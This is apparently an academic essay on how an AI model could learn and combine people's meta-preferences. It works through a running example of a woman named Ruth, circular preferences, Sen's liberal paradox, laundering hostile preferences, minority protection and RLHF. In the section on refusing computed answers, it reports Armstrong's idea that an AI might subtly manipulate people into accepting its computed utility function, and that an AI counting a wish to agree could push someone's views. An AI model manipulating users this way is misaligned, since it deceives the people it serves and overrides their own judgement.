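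They are right that no procedure for learning meta-preferences is neutral, but the objection would be more damaging if some alternative avoided such assumptions. Edelman and colleagues propose models that record what a value is and why someone holds it, which would help a system distinguish Ruth's considered view from guilt. But these models also depend on a theory of what values are, and Edelman and colleagues describe them as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

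### How often the default would decide

None of these studies measured how often people have a meta-preference strong enough to override a default. Any estimate has to treat the weights, the rule and the common unit separately, because the evidence differs for each.

People probably have a view about weights. Nearly everyone in *WeBuildAI* had one when asked, so a system that asks might need default weights for only a minority of people in familiar decisions. It would need these defaults more often in hard cases. Six of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed were unsure of some of their judgements, though the sample is too small to give a precise rate. A system that only observed behaviour would need default weights for almost everyone, or would have to rely instead on its own assumptions about why people act as they do.

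Views about the rule appear to be less common, which fits Armstrong's guess that few people have strong intuitions about method. The pantry director had such a view, and a rule could partly describe the tastes of Moore and colleagues' participants. But nobody in these studies chose between the sum, the Nash product and max-min as rules for their own lives. Until researchers ask people to make that choice, a designer should expect the default rule to apply in most cases. This will often make no difference, because the plausible rules recommend the same option.

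The default would almost always set the common unit. No participant in any of these studies expressed a view about whether to normalise values by range or by variance, and probably few people have one. Ruth could tell her assistant to give her father more weight, but the assistant would still have to decide how much weight he started with.

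## Preferences that refer to themselves or to each other

Even an assistant that knew everything Ruth thinks about weighing might not get a definite answer, because some of her views could be about each other. Suppose she decides at her desk that the judgements she makes at her father's bedside are sentimental and should count for nothing. At his bedside, she decides that the judgements she makes at her desk are cold and should count for nothing. The assistant can't follow either view without ignoring the other.

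This is circular. Deferring to meta-preferences can also start a regress, as when a town votes on its voting rule. Ruth may have conflicting views about how to combine P and Q, and then about how to combine those views.

### Where the levels stop

Few people have preferences about their preferences beyond the second or third level. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines enjoying reality television, wishing he preferred Handel, and hating himself for the snobbery of that wish. The self-reproach involves a third-order preference, and Pettigrew finds anything higher a little far-fetched. So the regress usually ends in practice, but only because the person has no further views. If two of Ruth's third-order views conflict and she has no fourth-order view, we have to choose between them on some basis that doesn't come from her.

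Pettigrew is mainly interested in people whose values will change, sometimes because of the choice they are making. In one of his examples, a person deciding whether to adopt a child would rather stay childless, but wishes they wanted to be a parent, and will come to want it after adopting. One proposal, close to an idea of the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, is to defer to the higher-order preference and adopt.

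Pettigrew objects that higher-order preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. A person might want to stay childless and approve of wanting that, but after adopting a child, they would want to be a parent and approve of wanting that too. Their higher-order preferences conflict between the two futures, and their preferences at the next level up may conflict as well. A person could also disapprove of their preference in either future.

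He also objects that nothing in principle gives the higher-order preference priority. Someone who believes it is colder than 15 degrees but denies it is colder than 30 can become consistent by giving up either opinion. Ruth could likewise resolve her conflict by dropping the view that her father should count for more.

The objection about change has less force against Armstrong's procedure, which uses a person's preferences at roughly one time. But the procedure avoids the problem only by favouring the present Ruth over the one who might come home from the residency convinced that the book should come first. The objection about priority is harder to answer. Armstrong lets a strong value survive a weak meta-preference, but in his 2019 version meta-preferences adjust values and never the reverse. So however much Ruth loves something, that can't reduce the weight of a meta-preference against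 it.

### Three ways to settle a circle

Suppose P and Q each have a weight of 0.5 and each fully rejects the other, which is an endorsement of −1.

One remedy is to rank the preferences in a strict order and let each one change only the weights of those below it. This always produces an answer, and it is easy to defend when one preference is about another but not the reverse. But P and Q are about each other. Whichever is ranked higher keeps its weight of 0.5, and the other's weight falls to zero, so whoever chooses the order decides the outcome.

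In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong averaged each preference's adjusted weight over every possible order of the preferences, so he didn't have to pick one. For each order, the system goes through the preferences in turn and applies his usual weight formula, counting only endorsements from preferences earlier in that order. P gets 0.5 and Q gets 0 when P comes first, and the reverse when Q comes first, so each averages 0.25. Armstrong did not claim that this rule reflects any deep insight.

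The third remedy looks for a fixed point, a set of weights that reproduces itself when the system applies all the endorsements at once. If *p* and *q* are the weights of P and Q, a fixed point has to satisfy

*p* = max(0, 0.5 − *q*) and *q* = max(0, 0.5 − *p*)

Weights of 0.25 each satisfy both equations, as does any other split that adds up to 0.5, such as 0.5 and 0 or 0.1 and 0.4. Ruth's views don't determine the split, but it can decide whether she goes abroad. Suppose the book and her father each start with a weight of 1, and P then adds its weight to the book while Q adds its weight to her father. Ruth takes the residency only if the book weighs more than about 1.43 times as much as her father, which requires P to have more than about 0.47 of the 0.5 available. She therefore goes abroad if P has 0.5 and Q has 0, but stays at home if each has 0.25.

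Now suppose that at her desk Ruth thinks her bedside judgements deserve extra weight, and at the bedside she thinks the same of her desk judgements. Each view now fully endorses the other. Whichever view comes first stays at 0.5 and the other rises to 1, so Armstrong's average is 0.75 for each. A fixed point would need *p* to be 0.5 more than *q* and *q* to be 0.5 more than *p*, which is impossible for finite numbers. Armstrong doesn't let a preference endorse itself, but here each one strengthens itself through the other.

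The table also includes two milder cases, in which the endorsements are −0.5 and 0.5.

| How P and Q treat each other | Strict ordering, P on top | Average over orders | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reject | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 each | every split adding to 0.5 |
| Half reject | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.375 each | 0.33 each |
| Half endorse | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.625 each | 1 each |
| Fully endorse | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 each | none |

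Fixed points can also be very sensitive to small errors. If P and Q fully reject each other and P's weight is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the only fixed point gives P all of its 0.51 and Q nothing. The average changes only slightly, to 0.26 for P and 0.25 for Q. Since no system could measure Ruth's attitudes to two decimal places, this is a strong reason to prefer the average here.

A designer could force a fixed point in the case of full endorsement by capping the weights. Both preferences would end up at 10 with a cap of 10 and at 100 with a cap of 100, so the result depends on the cap and hardly at all on Ruth. Weakening the endorsements is more principled. If the endorsements that each preference receives always add up to less than 1, ignoring their signs, there is exactly one fixed point, and the system can find it by repeating the adjustment. But if the designer multiplies every endorsement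 by 0.9 to ensure this, P and Q settle at 5 each, ten times their original weight. Full rejection would also be weakened, so a meta-preference with a weight of 0.5 could no longer completely remove a value of the same weight.

In a comment on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a reader suggested copying the preferences onto many levels. Each level would adjust only the one below, and the system would track how the bottom level changes as more levels are added. When P and Q fully reject each other, one level gives them 0.5 each, two levels give them 0, three give them 0.5 again, and the weights keep alternating with each added level. The reader thought this could handle contradictions. It could help an assistant find them and ask Ruth about them, but it doesn't resolve them.

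Averaging over orders halves the effect of a meta-preference even when there is no circle. The number of orders also grows from two for two preferences to more than 3.6 million for ten, though a system could estimate the average from a random sample. Combining remedies seems better than using any one alone. The system could use a strict ordering wherever one preference is about another and not the reverse, and average over orders only within a circle. Ruth's plain wish for her father to count for more would then have its full effect, and P and Q would get 0.25 each.

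### When uncertainty settles by itself

People who are unsure which moral theory is right, which philosophers call normative uncertainty, face a similar regress. They need a method for acting under that uncertainty, but they may be unsure which method is right, and unsure how to deal with that. A theorem shows that a person can reach a definite answer without being certain at any level.

Suppose Ruth can send her manuscript to a demanding publisher. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection is worth 0, and the two are equally likely. She is evenly divided between two methods for valuing this gamble. One takes the average of the possible values. The other is more cautious and takes the midpoint between the average and the worst value. The gamble is worth 0.5 by the averaging method and 0.25 by the cautious one. Since she doesn't know which number is right, she applies both methods to these two numbers,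 then to the two results, and so on.

| Level | Averaging method | Cautious method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.016 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both values approach 1/3. If Ruth could have a certain 1/3 instead, the two options would be equally good. She would have to prove this from the pattern rather than by going up the levels, because at every finite level the averaging method puts the gamble slightly above 1/3 and the cautious method puts it slightly below.

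The theorem assumes that all the values are on a common scale. It also has these conditions:

- There are finitely many methods, and each gives an answer in every case.
- Small changes in the values a method starts from make only small changes in its answer.
- The same methods apply at every level, with the same probabilities.
- When the values in dispute differ, the answer lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

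A second version of the theorem drops the conditions about small changes and using the same methods at every level. Without these conditions, the range of values may stop shrinking before it reaches a single number, so the proof must continue past all the finite levels.

The condition that answers lie strictly inside the range is the most fragile. Suppose a gamble has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. Ruth is 99 per cent confident in the averaging method and 1 per cent confident in a method that uses only the worst case. The averaging method values the gamble at 0.99 at the first level and about 0.98 at the second, and each further level multiplies the value by 0.99. After 917 levels the value is below 0.0001, so a certain 0.0001 ranks above a 99 per cent chance of 1. If she also gives some credence to a method that uses only the best case, the range never shrinks.

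A version of this could work for preferences about rules. Suppose Ruth wants some mixture of the sum and max-min, and two of her views favour different proportions. If both views also apply to the choice between the proportions, and both favour compromise, applying them repeatedly could make them converge on a single mixture. As in the theorem, this requires a common scale that stays the same from level to level.

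Endorsements don't work this way, because they add to or subtract from weights instead of averaging them. When P and Q fully endorse each other, the system raises both from 0.5 to 1 and then to 1.5, so the weights leave the range they started in. The condition of using the same methods at every level is also harder to justify for preferences. A person who is unsure about morality is looking for a right answer and has some reason to treat her doubts alike at every level. But Ruth might want to be cautious about her career without wanting to be cautious about choosing between cautious rules. She can also be quite certain that she holds both P and Q, so her problem isn't uncertainty.

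### A demand for total simplicity

The total utilitarians Armstrong mentions, who object to even a tiny share of anything else, are a hard case for all three remedies.

In Armstrong's population ethics example, using the illustrative numbers from earlier, the subject starts with weights of 3 for total welfare, 3 for equality and 4 for fit with her examples of good and bad societies. She then insists on total welfare alone, a demand that fully rejects the other two values. Under a strict ordering, if this demand has a weight of 2, it reduces equality to 1 and fit with her examples to 2. She loses much of what she cared about but still has a mixture, which she objected to. She gets the pure theory only if her demand weighs at least 4. Fixed points give the same results because neither of the rejected values affects the demand's weight.

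Averaging over the orders never gives her the pure theory. The demand comes after equality in half of the orders and after her examples in half, so equality keeps a weight of at least 1.5 and her examples keep a weight of at least 2, even if the demand has a weight of a million.

Comparing whole theories and giving the pure one a bonus would be closer to what she wants. With these starting weights, the enormous population from the earlier example scores 6 and the smaller, flourishing world scores 8.1. Pure total utilitarianism ranks the enormous population higher, so that theory wins if its purity is worth more than 2.1 to her. This method respects her all-or-nothing view, but a small error in measuring the bonus could switch the system from one theory to the other. It also uses her mixed values to decide whether she should give them up, and a committed utilitarian would object to that too.

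### Refusing whatever the machine computes

Armstrong's other hard case is more ordinary, since many people dislike being told what they want. If an assistant announced Ruth's utility function, she might reject it simply because a machine had computed it. The assistant could revise the function to take her objection into account, but she would reject the revision for the same reason.

If a person rejects every answer computed from people's values, there is no fixed point, meaning an answer that still holds after she reacts to it. A strict ordering doesn't help, because she rejects whatever the whole ordering produces. Averaging just produces another answer for her to reject.

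Armstrong replies that a refusal that applies equally to every answer can be ignored. If Ruth dislikes each possible function by 0.4, subtracting 0.4 from all of them leaves their ranking unchanged. If her dislike varies, the system can weigh it like any other preference. Suppose she dislikes a finished verdict by 0.4 but a function she helped to revise by only 0.1. Involving her is then worthwhile unless it makes the result worse by more than 0.3 in other ways. Armstrong later proposed involving people in this way because they may object to how they get the answer more than to the answer itself. He also suggested that if the function were known to be fairly safe, the AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader replied that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more, which seems right.

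The opposite wish, to agree with the AI, can also cause problems. If Ruth is equally likely to end up giving her father a weight of 0 or 1, Armstrong's 2018 method of averaging over possible futures uses 0.5, and she will disagree with the AI either way. An AI that counted her wish to agree would have a reason to push her towards 0.5. Armstrong recognised that people might find this dubious.

Ruth's refusal could also mean that she wants to make the decision herself. An assistant can satisfy this preference about who decides without computing a final answer, by setting out the residency and the months with her father and leaving the choice to her. This doesn't help when the assistant has to make a decision and can't ask her.

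### Whether the default at the top is a defect

Armstrong's procedure combines a person's highest meta-preferences by a default rule that she didn't choose. None of the remedies for circles can do without such a rule, so needing one isn't clearly a defect. With a strict ordering, someone has to decide whether P or Q ranks higher. Averaging treats all orders equally, which is also a choice, and a fixed-point method needs a way to pick one split when there are many, or to create a fixed point when there is none.

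In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) argues that designers run into a regress when they try to avoid arbitrary choices about AI systems that make moral decisions. She thinks existing strategies for handling the parallel regress in normative uncertainty stop at a point that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and that designers can do better. But even a better stopping point would be one that Ruth hadn't chosen, unless she had a view about it.

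Some philosophers accept the same conclusion about normative uncertainty and hold that at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe. One candidate is that people should act on their beliefs about what they have most reason to do. Without such a norm, if a person's certainty were always final, anything they became certain was rational would be rational, however foolish their reasons. A default can similarly protect someone whose meta-preferences have reinforced each other in a circle.

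The assistant therefore needs a default for cases where Ruth's highest-level views conflict, form a circle or run out. If she has one clear view at the top and nothing opposes it, the assistant can simply follow that view. Armstrong's mixture gives the default some weight even then, which is unnecessary.

A designer can also check how much the choice of default matters in a particular decision. With P and Q, the residency wins only if the rule gives P nearly all the weight, and Ruth could tell the assistant whether she thinks her judgement at her desk deserves that much.

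## Preferences about how other people's values should count

Ruth's view about the residency concerns two things she values herself. When she wants her father to count for more, she means that her love for him should count for more, not that his wishes should count for more than other people's. But people also have views about how much each person's wishes should count. Suppose Ruth's father would love her to stay but doesn't want his wish to influence her. A cousin who visits him every week thinks her own wishes about his care should count double. An aunt thinks nobody should give any weight to a novelist's ambitions.

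The father wants one of his own values to count for less, the cousin wants her values to count for more than other people's, and the aunt wants someone else's values to count for less. All three have meta-preferences, but the case for following Ruth's was that she gets both the gain and the loss. If a system follows the cousin's or the aunt's, other people bear the loss.

### Giving up influence

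The father's wish is the easiest to follow because he is giving up his own influence, but it can still affect others. In the ten-person example, where nine people prefer option A, the tenth prefers B and C is a compromise, the sum selects A. If six of the nine asked for their preferences not to count, C would win by 3.1 to 3, and the remaining three would each get 0.8 instead of 1. They might be disappointed, but they could not complain of unequal treatment, since everyone who wants an equal weight still has one.

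The system should pay more attention to why a person wants to count for less. Ruth's father may want this because he thinks the decision is hers. Someone else might want it because her family has always told her that her wishes are selfish, which is a much worse reason. Armstrong would give less weight to the meta-preference of the man whose sect taught him to disown his love for his daughter, and the woman's case seems similar.

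### Claiming more influence

The cousin's wish is more dangerous. Suppose a system adds up ten people's utilities and lets each person set their own weight. If nine of them each claim a weight of 1, the tenth can still claim any weight she likes.

| Tenth person's claim | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 7.9 | A |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 9.3 | C |
| 25 | 9 | 25 | 24.7 | B |

A person who claims a weight of 25 for her values overrules the other nine people. She may sincerely think her values deserve that weight, but she has a reason to claim it even if she doesn't, because she gets a utility of 0 from A, 0.7 from C and 1 from B. The system can't check the claim against her utility function, because the unit of that function is arbitrary.

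The nine have the same reason to exaggerate. One of them, acting alone, could bring back A by claiming 80, which puts A ahead of C by 88 to 87.9. The tenth person could then claim 235 and get B again. Without a limit on claims, somebody can always get a better result by claiming more, so the claims are no evidence of how much anyone cares.

A cap stops the escalation. If nobody can claim more than 3, all ten will probably claim 3, and A wins by 27 to 23.7, just as it would if nobody had claimed anything. But if the nine honestly claim 1 and only the tenth claims 3, she gets C. A cap therefore limits how much people can gain by exaggerating, but still favours those who exaggerate over those who don't.

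Another remedy is to give everyone an equal budget of weight. Suppose the group has ten decisions to make and each person has ten points to divide among them. If the others spend one point on each decision, the tenth person can get C by spending three points on this one, but then has only seven for the other nine. This gives her a reason to spend her points on what matters most to her, but also a reason to be tactical. If she spends two points on this decision, A still wins, while 2.6 points would be enough for C. If she can guess what the others will do, her best choice is to spend either 2.6 points or none, and neither number measures how much she cares. Equal budgets also assume that everyone has about the same amount at stake overall, which may be false.

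Even so, a fixed total for each person would prevent a problem that could arise when combining the results of Armstrong's procedure for many people. In the earlier example, a man's wish for more self-restraint lowered the combined weight of bacon and slimness from 1.3 to 1.1. If a system added his weighted utilities to other people's without rescaling them, he could lose influence over the group just because he disapproves of his own appetite, while someone who approved of everything she valued could gain influence. Rescaling each person's weights to a fixed total afterwards lets a meta-preference move weight between that person's own values without taking any from other people.

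### The liberal paradox

Giving everyone equal weight doesn't stop people from having preferences about each other's lives, and these can cause problems even when nobody adds preferences together. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with matters that seem to be nobody else's business, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Sen thinks society should leave this choice to you even if most people care which you choose.

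*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) retells Sen's best-known example. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would rather not read it, but he would mind even more if his lewd neighbour enjoyed it. The neighbour would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
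| Prude | nobody reads it | prude reads it | neighbour reads it |
| Neighbour | prude reads it | neighbour reads it | nobody reads it |

If the prude isn't going to read the book, whether the neighbour reads it is the neighbour's business. He wants to, so his reading it should rank above nobody reading it. If the neighbour isn't going to read it, the prude should likewise be free to leave it alone, so nobody reading it should rank above the prude reading it. But both of them would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so under the Pareto principle the prude reading it should rank above the neighbour reading it. The ranking therefore runs in a circle:

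prude reads > neighbour reads > nobody reads > prude reads

Sen proved that the conflict doesn't depend on this example. If people can have any preferences at all, no rule can always respect unanimous preferences, give even two people the final say over one personal matter each, and avoid such circles. He concluded that a rule must sometimes override unanimous preferences. Allan Gibbard would instead let the prude agree to read the book in exchange for the neighbour not reading it. Sen objected that the neighbour couldn't make sure the prude read it. Chang replies that this makes the deal hard to enforce but doesn't make it a bad deal.

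In 1976 Sen suggested another solution, based on the idea that a person can have a preference without wanting it to count. The neighbour might still enjoy the thought of the prude's discomfort but believe that what the prude reads is up to the prude. If he asks the system to ignore his wish about the prude, only his wish to read the book himself counts. There is then no unanimous preference for making the prude read it, so the circle disappears and the neighbour gets the book. Sen called the amended principle the conditional Pareto principle. It works even if only one of the two asks for a preference to be ignored. The neighbour's attitude here is the same as Ruth's father's.

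Chang doubts that this departs from the Pareto principle. If the neighbour would refuse the deal on principle, then all things considered he doesn't prefer it, so the two never had a unanimous preference. Sen uses "preference" to mean what a person desires or what would make him happier, while Chang uses it to mean what the person would choose after taking his principles into account. They agree about the result here, but a system that only predicted what the neighbour would enjoy would give the book to the prude. To get the result they agree on, the system has to learn how the neighbour wants his enjoyment to count.

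Sen's solution depends on people's goodwill, so it doesn't help when a prude and a neighbour both want their wishes about each other to count, or in the case of Ruth's aunt.

### Leaving out preferences without permission

When utilities are added up, mild hostility from many people can outweigh serious harm to a few. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that they dislike even knowing it is there. Adding up everyone's utilities could then favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real hatred is never intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that it needn't be intense if enough people share it. Suppose each of ten people would lose 100 units of utility by being removed, and each prejudiced person would gain 0.01. The total would favour removal once there were more than 100,000 prejudiced people. Reducing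 the weight of hostile preferences by 99 per cent would only raise that threshold to ten million. Chang therefore thinks a liberal theory has to exclude these preferences entirely. Armstrong's idea of giving terrible meta-preferences less weight could fail in the same way in a large population.

Harsanyi defended adding utilities, but he would exclude all clearly antisocial preferences, including "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even if they survived full information and careful reasoning. He thinks utilitarian concern for other people comes from goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but that part of his personality doesn't count when utilities are added.

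Deciding which preferences count as antisocial is difficult. Tenants who resent their landlord's wealth might be envious or might have noticed an injustice, and for many both are probably true. Harsanyi mentions an earlier distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but admits that its author gave no clear criterion for telling them apart. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart rejects excluding antisocial preferences. He holds that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because sadists do harm.

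Ronald Dworkin distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference about what other people get. A white applicant might support a law school's exclusion of black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a utilitarian should count only personal preferences, and Harsanyi came to agree with him.

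Dworkin argued that counting external preferences counts some people twice. Suppose eleven residents of the town have equally strong preferences about the field. Five would use a clinic and four would use a park. The other two would use neither, but they admire people who like parks. The clinic wins 5 to 4 if only personal preferences count, but the park wins 6 to 5 if the two admirers' preferences count too. The park users then get their way partly because two of their neighbours admire them.

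The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that excluding the admirers is undercounting, because each resident has one preference and two of them get no say. Chang agrees that excluding external preferences looks like a correction only to someone who has already decided they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he had meant double counting as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

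His fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarianism is itself a theory of how much people's preferences should count, and it holds that they should count equally. The Nazi's preference conflicts with that theory, so a utilitarian can't treat it as neutrally as a preference for tea. This is a strong argument against following the aunt's kind of meta-preference, but it also seems to exclude the preferences of everyone with a different theory of justice, including someone who wants the worst-off to come first. Chang also points out that a person can, without contradiction, think a theory false and still count people's wish to see it followed. The drawback is that the best policy then depends on how popular the false theory is.

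Chang accepts most of Dworkin's exclusion but, unlike Dworkin, counts people's preferences about their own lives even when those preferences come from moral views. If environmentalists enjoy recycling because of their convictions, a planner who ignored that enjoyment would see the recycling as wasted effort and have a reason to discourage it. For the same reason, a system should count Ruth's wish to be a dutiful daughter, but not a wish that all daughters be dutiful.

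The political theorist Robert Goodin used the term "laundering" for the removal of objectionable preferences, and he contrasted two ways to do it. An output filter, such as a legal right, blocks certain results after everyone's preferences have been added up. An input filter excludes some preferences before they are added up. Goodin favours input filters because counting people's wish to humiliate a minority already insults that minority, even if a right then prevents the humiliation.

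Goodin looked to people's own preferences for reasons to launder them. Someone may want to be rid of a preference, as Harriet does when she regrets wanting a co-worker to suffer. People may also agree to stop meddling in each other's lives if everyone else does the same. And a group that adds up preferences out of respect for people may have to ignore preferences that deny that respect.

These reasons are weakest for a person who is malicious and happy to be so. Goodin argued that even a sadist implicitly wants society to recognise his victims' dignity, because humiliating them would otherwise be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. But a system that accepted this kind of argument could attribute almost any convenient wish to anyone. Goodin conceded that we may want to remove some preferences even when people's own preferences can't justify it.

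### Armstrong's options

Armstrong considered the same problem when he asked how to combine different people's utility functions. One option is to weight each by some measure of intensity and add them. He worried that this could give a majority too much power, since so many preferences are about how other people live.

Another option is to remove every preference about other people, but this also removes most preferences about society and culture, including the wish for strangers to have basic rights or be free from oppression.

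The last option is to remove only hostile preferences. Armstrong suspects that delegates in a moral parliament would reach this compromise, because most people care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. He admits that hostile preferences are hard to define, since wanting higher status is difficult to separate from wanting other people to have lower status. Under this option, people could still support punishment to deter crime or to satisfy a victim, but their wish to see wrongdoers suffer as a matter of abstract justice would no longer count.

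The options can give different results for the ten people. Suppose six of the nine sympathize with the tenth person and each gain 0.2, on top of the original numbers, if the group chooses C. The other three dislike her and each lose 0.2 if it does.

| What the system adds up | A | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9 | 8.5 | A |
| No preferences about others | 9 | 7.9 | A |
| Everything except hostile preferences | 9 | 9.1 | C |

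Removing all preferences about others protects the tenth person from her enemies but also takes away her friends' support. Dworkin would accept that, because he doesn't think her prospects should depend on whether people like her. If she had three friends instead of six, A would win under all three options. Removing hostility can help a person with many sympathisers, but it doesn't help someone the majority ignores.

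### Whether moral views are like tastes

Some wishes about other people express moral beliefs rather than kindness or hostility. A resident may believe it is simply right that sick people should come first, or that the town should count everyone's happiness equally. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, shows why it may be a mistake for a system to treat such a view as a taste and add it to the other tastes.

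Adler distinguishes several reasons for combining preferences. If the purpose is to measure how well off people are, only self-interested preferences are relevant, so moral views don't belong. If the purpose is to hold a vote, the result should plausibly respect voters' agreement whatever their motives. He is mainly interested in another purpose, which comes from ideal-advisor theories in philosophy. On these theories, what is morally better depends on what a group of people would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. Only impartial preferences count for this purpose, which is nearly the opposite of the test for well-being.

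Impartial people might still disagree, and Adler asks what would then be morally better. He assumes that there are at least three options, that the advisers might rank them in any way, and that every adviser counts equally. The moral ranking must also respect agreement among them, and its ranking of any two options must depend only on how the advisers rank those two. Only one rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, meets his full set of conditions. Under this rule, if even one adviser strictly prefers one option and another strictly prefers the other, the two options are not comparable, meaning that neither is morally better and they aren't equally good.

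Suppose the ten people's rankings were idealised moral views of this kind. Nine would rank A above C above B, and the tenth would rank B above C above A. They disagree about every pair, so under Adler's conditions the Unanimity Rule ranks none of the options, even though nine of the ten people agree. If the same rankings were tastes, the sum would select A.

That seems right for a question with a true answer, since a popular belief can be false. But it leaves a town without a decision about its empty field. Adler notes that other rules, such as majority voting, become possible if some patterns of disagreement can't occur, though a further consistency condition and one mild addition lead back to the Unanimity Rule. The result could also depend on how strongly the advisers hold their views. But a system would then have to measure the strength of moral convictions, and people could exaggerate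 their convictions just as they exaggerate their weights.

So a system can treat a moral view as a vote or an argument, but it shouldn't treat the view as more evidence of what would make someone's life go well. It can also check whether the view is impartial. The belief that the worst-off should come first, whoever they are, might pass. The cousin's belief that her own wishes should count double fails unless she would accept the same rule for anyone who visited as often, and the aunt's contempt for novelists also fails.

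### What each position can follow

The position that a person's own meta-preferences should govern can handle the case of Ruth and her father. It can let anyone move weight between their own values or give some of it up, but it can't let people set their weight relative to others, because their claims conflict. If the tenth person thinks she should count for 25 and the nine think she should count for nothing, no system can follow them all. The position therefore needs a common rule for dividing weight between people, under which each person's share stays the same size whatever they think of it.

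Under a fixed rule, none of these wishes determines how people's values are weighed, but somebody still has to decide which preferences to include in the utility functions the rule combines. If those functions include preferences about other people, the aunt's view can still affect the result as an ordinary wish for Ruth to fail, even though nobody has given that view any authority.

Idealising preferences could remove some hostility, since people often dislike a group because of false beliefs about it. But Harsanyi excludes malice separately because he thinks a well-informed, careful person could still be malicious. The cousin might also reflect for years and still care most about her own wishes. Someone who wants reflection to set the weights between people therefore has to require impartiality as well as knowledge, which adds a moral requirement to the task of finding out what a person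 really wants.

If the group chooses the rule, everyone's views about how much others should count can affect the choice. Having to argue in public may improve those views. Goodin describes village meetings in Thailand at which people's votes on public works differed from what they had said beforehand, and the community's interests mattered more as the discussion went on. This gives some reason to hope that a resident who wants newcomers to count for half would be reluctant to say so in front of them. If he isn't reluctant and most residents agree with him, the newcomers will count for half unless the group has ruled that out before the vote.

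## Keeping minority values when many people's values are combined

Newcomers can end up with nothing even in a town that counts them equally. In the ten-person example, everyone has the same weight, but option A has the highest sum even though it is the tenth person's worst outcome. Her values are included in the calculation but don't affect the result. They wouldn't even if her preferences were different, because moving from A to C would lower the other nine people's total by 1.8, and on a scale from 0 to 1 she can gain at most 1.

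### Four kinds of protection

Someone who wants to preserve minority values might want any of four things:

- **Some influence on every decision.** Each person's preferences can make a difference to what happens, even if only a small one.
- **A proportional share of decisions.** A tenth of the people get their way about a tenth of the time.
- **A guaranteed minimum.** Nobody falls below a certain level, however much other people would gain.
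- **A veto over grave harms.** A minority can block an option that would seriously harm it, but has no special power over other decisions.

Suppose the ten people face the same choice every month, as in the moral parliament. They could give each group its preferred option in a share of the months proportional to its size, choose A in some months and the compromise in others, or choose the compromise every month.

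| Policy | Each of the nine | Tenth person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| A nine times in ten, B once | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| A and C equally often | 0.9 | 0.35 | 8.45 |
| Always C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.9 |

Time-sharing between A and B gives each group its proportional share. It requires only each person's favourite option, so nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. But it misses the gains that delegates in the moral parliament could make by mixing A with C instead. Always choosing C gives the highest minimum utility, although neither group ever gets its favourite.

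Time-sharing also works only for decisions that come up repeatedly, so a town couldn't use it for a single decision about whether to build a park on a field. If option A polluted the tenth person's water, having A only nine months in ten would help her little. A veto over grave harms would rule A out completely. But if A merely bored her, the veto wouldn't apply, and she would again get nothing.

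### How one reward model loses minority preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described earlier for training language models on people's comparisons, can lose minority preferences at two points.

The first is when the reward model gives each answer a single score. If the ten people compared A, B and C as answers, A would win 90 per cent of its comparisons, C 50 per cent and B 10 per cent. The comparisons show that nine people prefer A to C, but not that C is nearly as good for them. So the reward model can't identify C as a compromise that would leave the nine only slightly worse off.

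More is lost when the developer trains the language model to get high scores. Halpern and colleagues give the usual formula, in which training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*s* · score)

Here *s* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer one answer and 45 per cent prefer another, and the model starts out giving each answer half the time. The answers' scores then differ by about 0.2. With *s* = 1, the model gives the more popular answer 55 per cent of the time, in proportion to its support. With *s* = 10 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and with *s* = 20, 98 per cent. The scores still reflected the minority's preference, but the training almost removed it from the model's answers.

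Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated the scoring stage with 60 programmed raters. One group of 20 preferred concise answers, another detailed answers and the third technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts, following their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time. A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons agreed with held-out raters only 46.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers they had preferred and trained a separate model for each. Agreement rose to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

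Gopinadh and colleagues describe the result as a majority dominating two minorities, but they gave all three groups the same number of raters, so group size can't explain why one group did better. The pooled model also did worse than a coin toss. The simulation is reasonable evidence that one score can't fit three conflicting tastes, but it doesn't measure how much a small group loses to a large one.

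### Frontier models that go against majorities

Popular values can be lost too. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same ten dilemmas, each of which set two of five values against each other. In one, a user with little savings and no new job has had a bad day and wants help writing a letter resigning immediately. The assistant can talk through the user's finances first, which counts as helpfulness, or just write the letter, which counts as autonomy.

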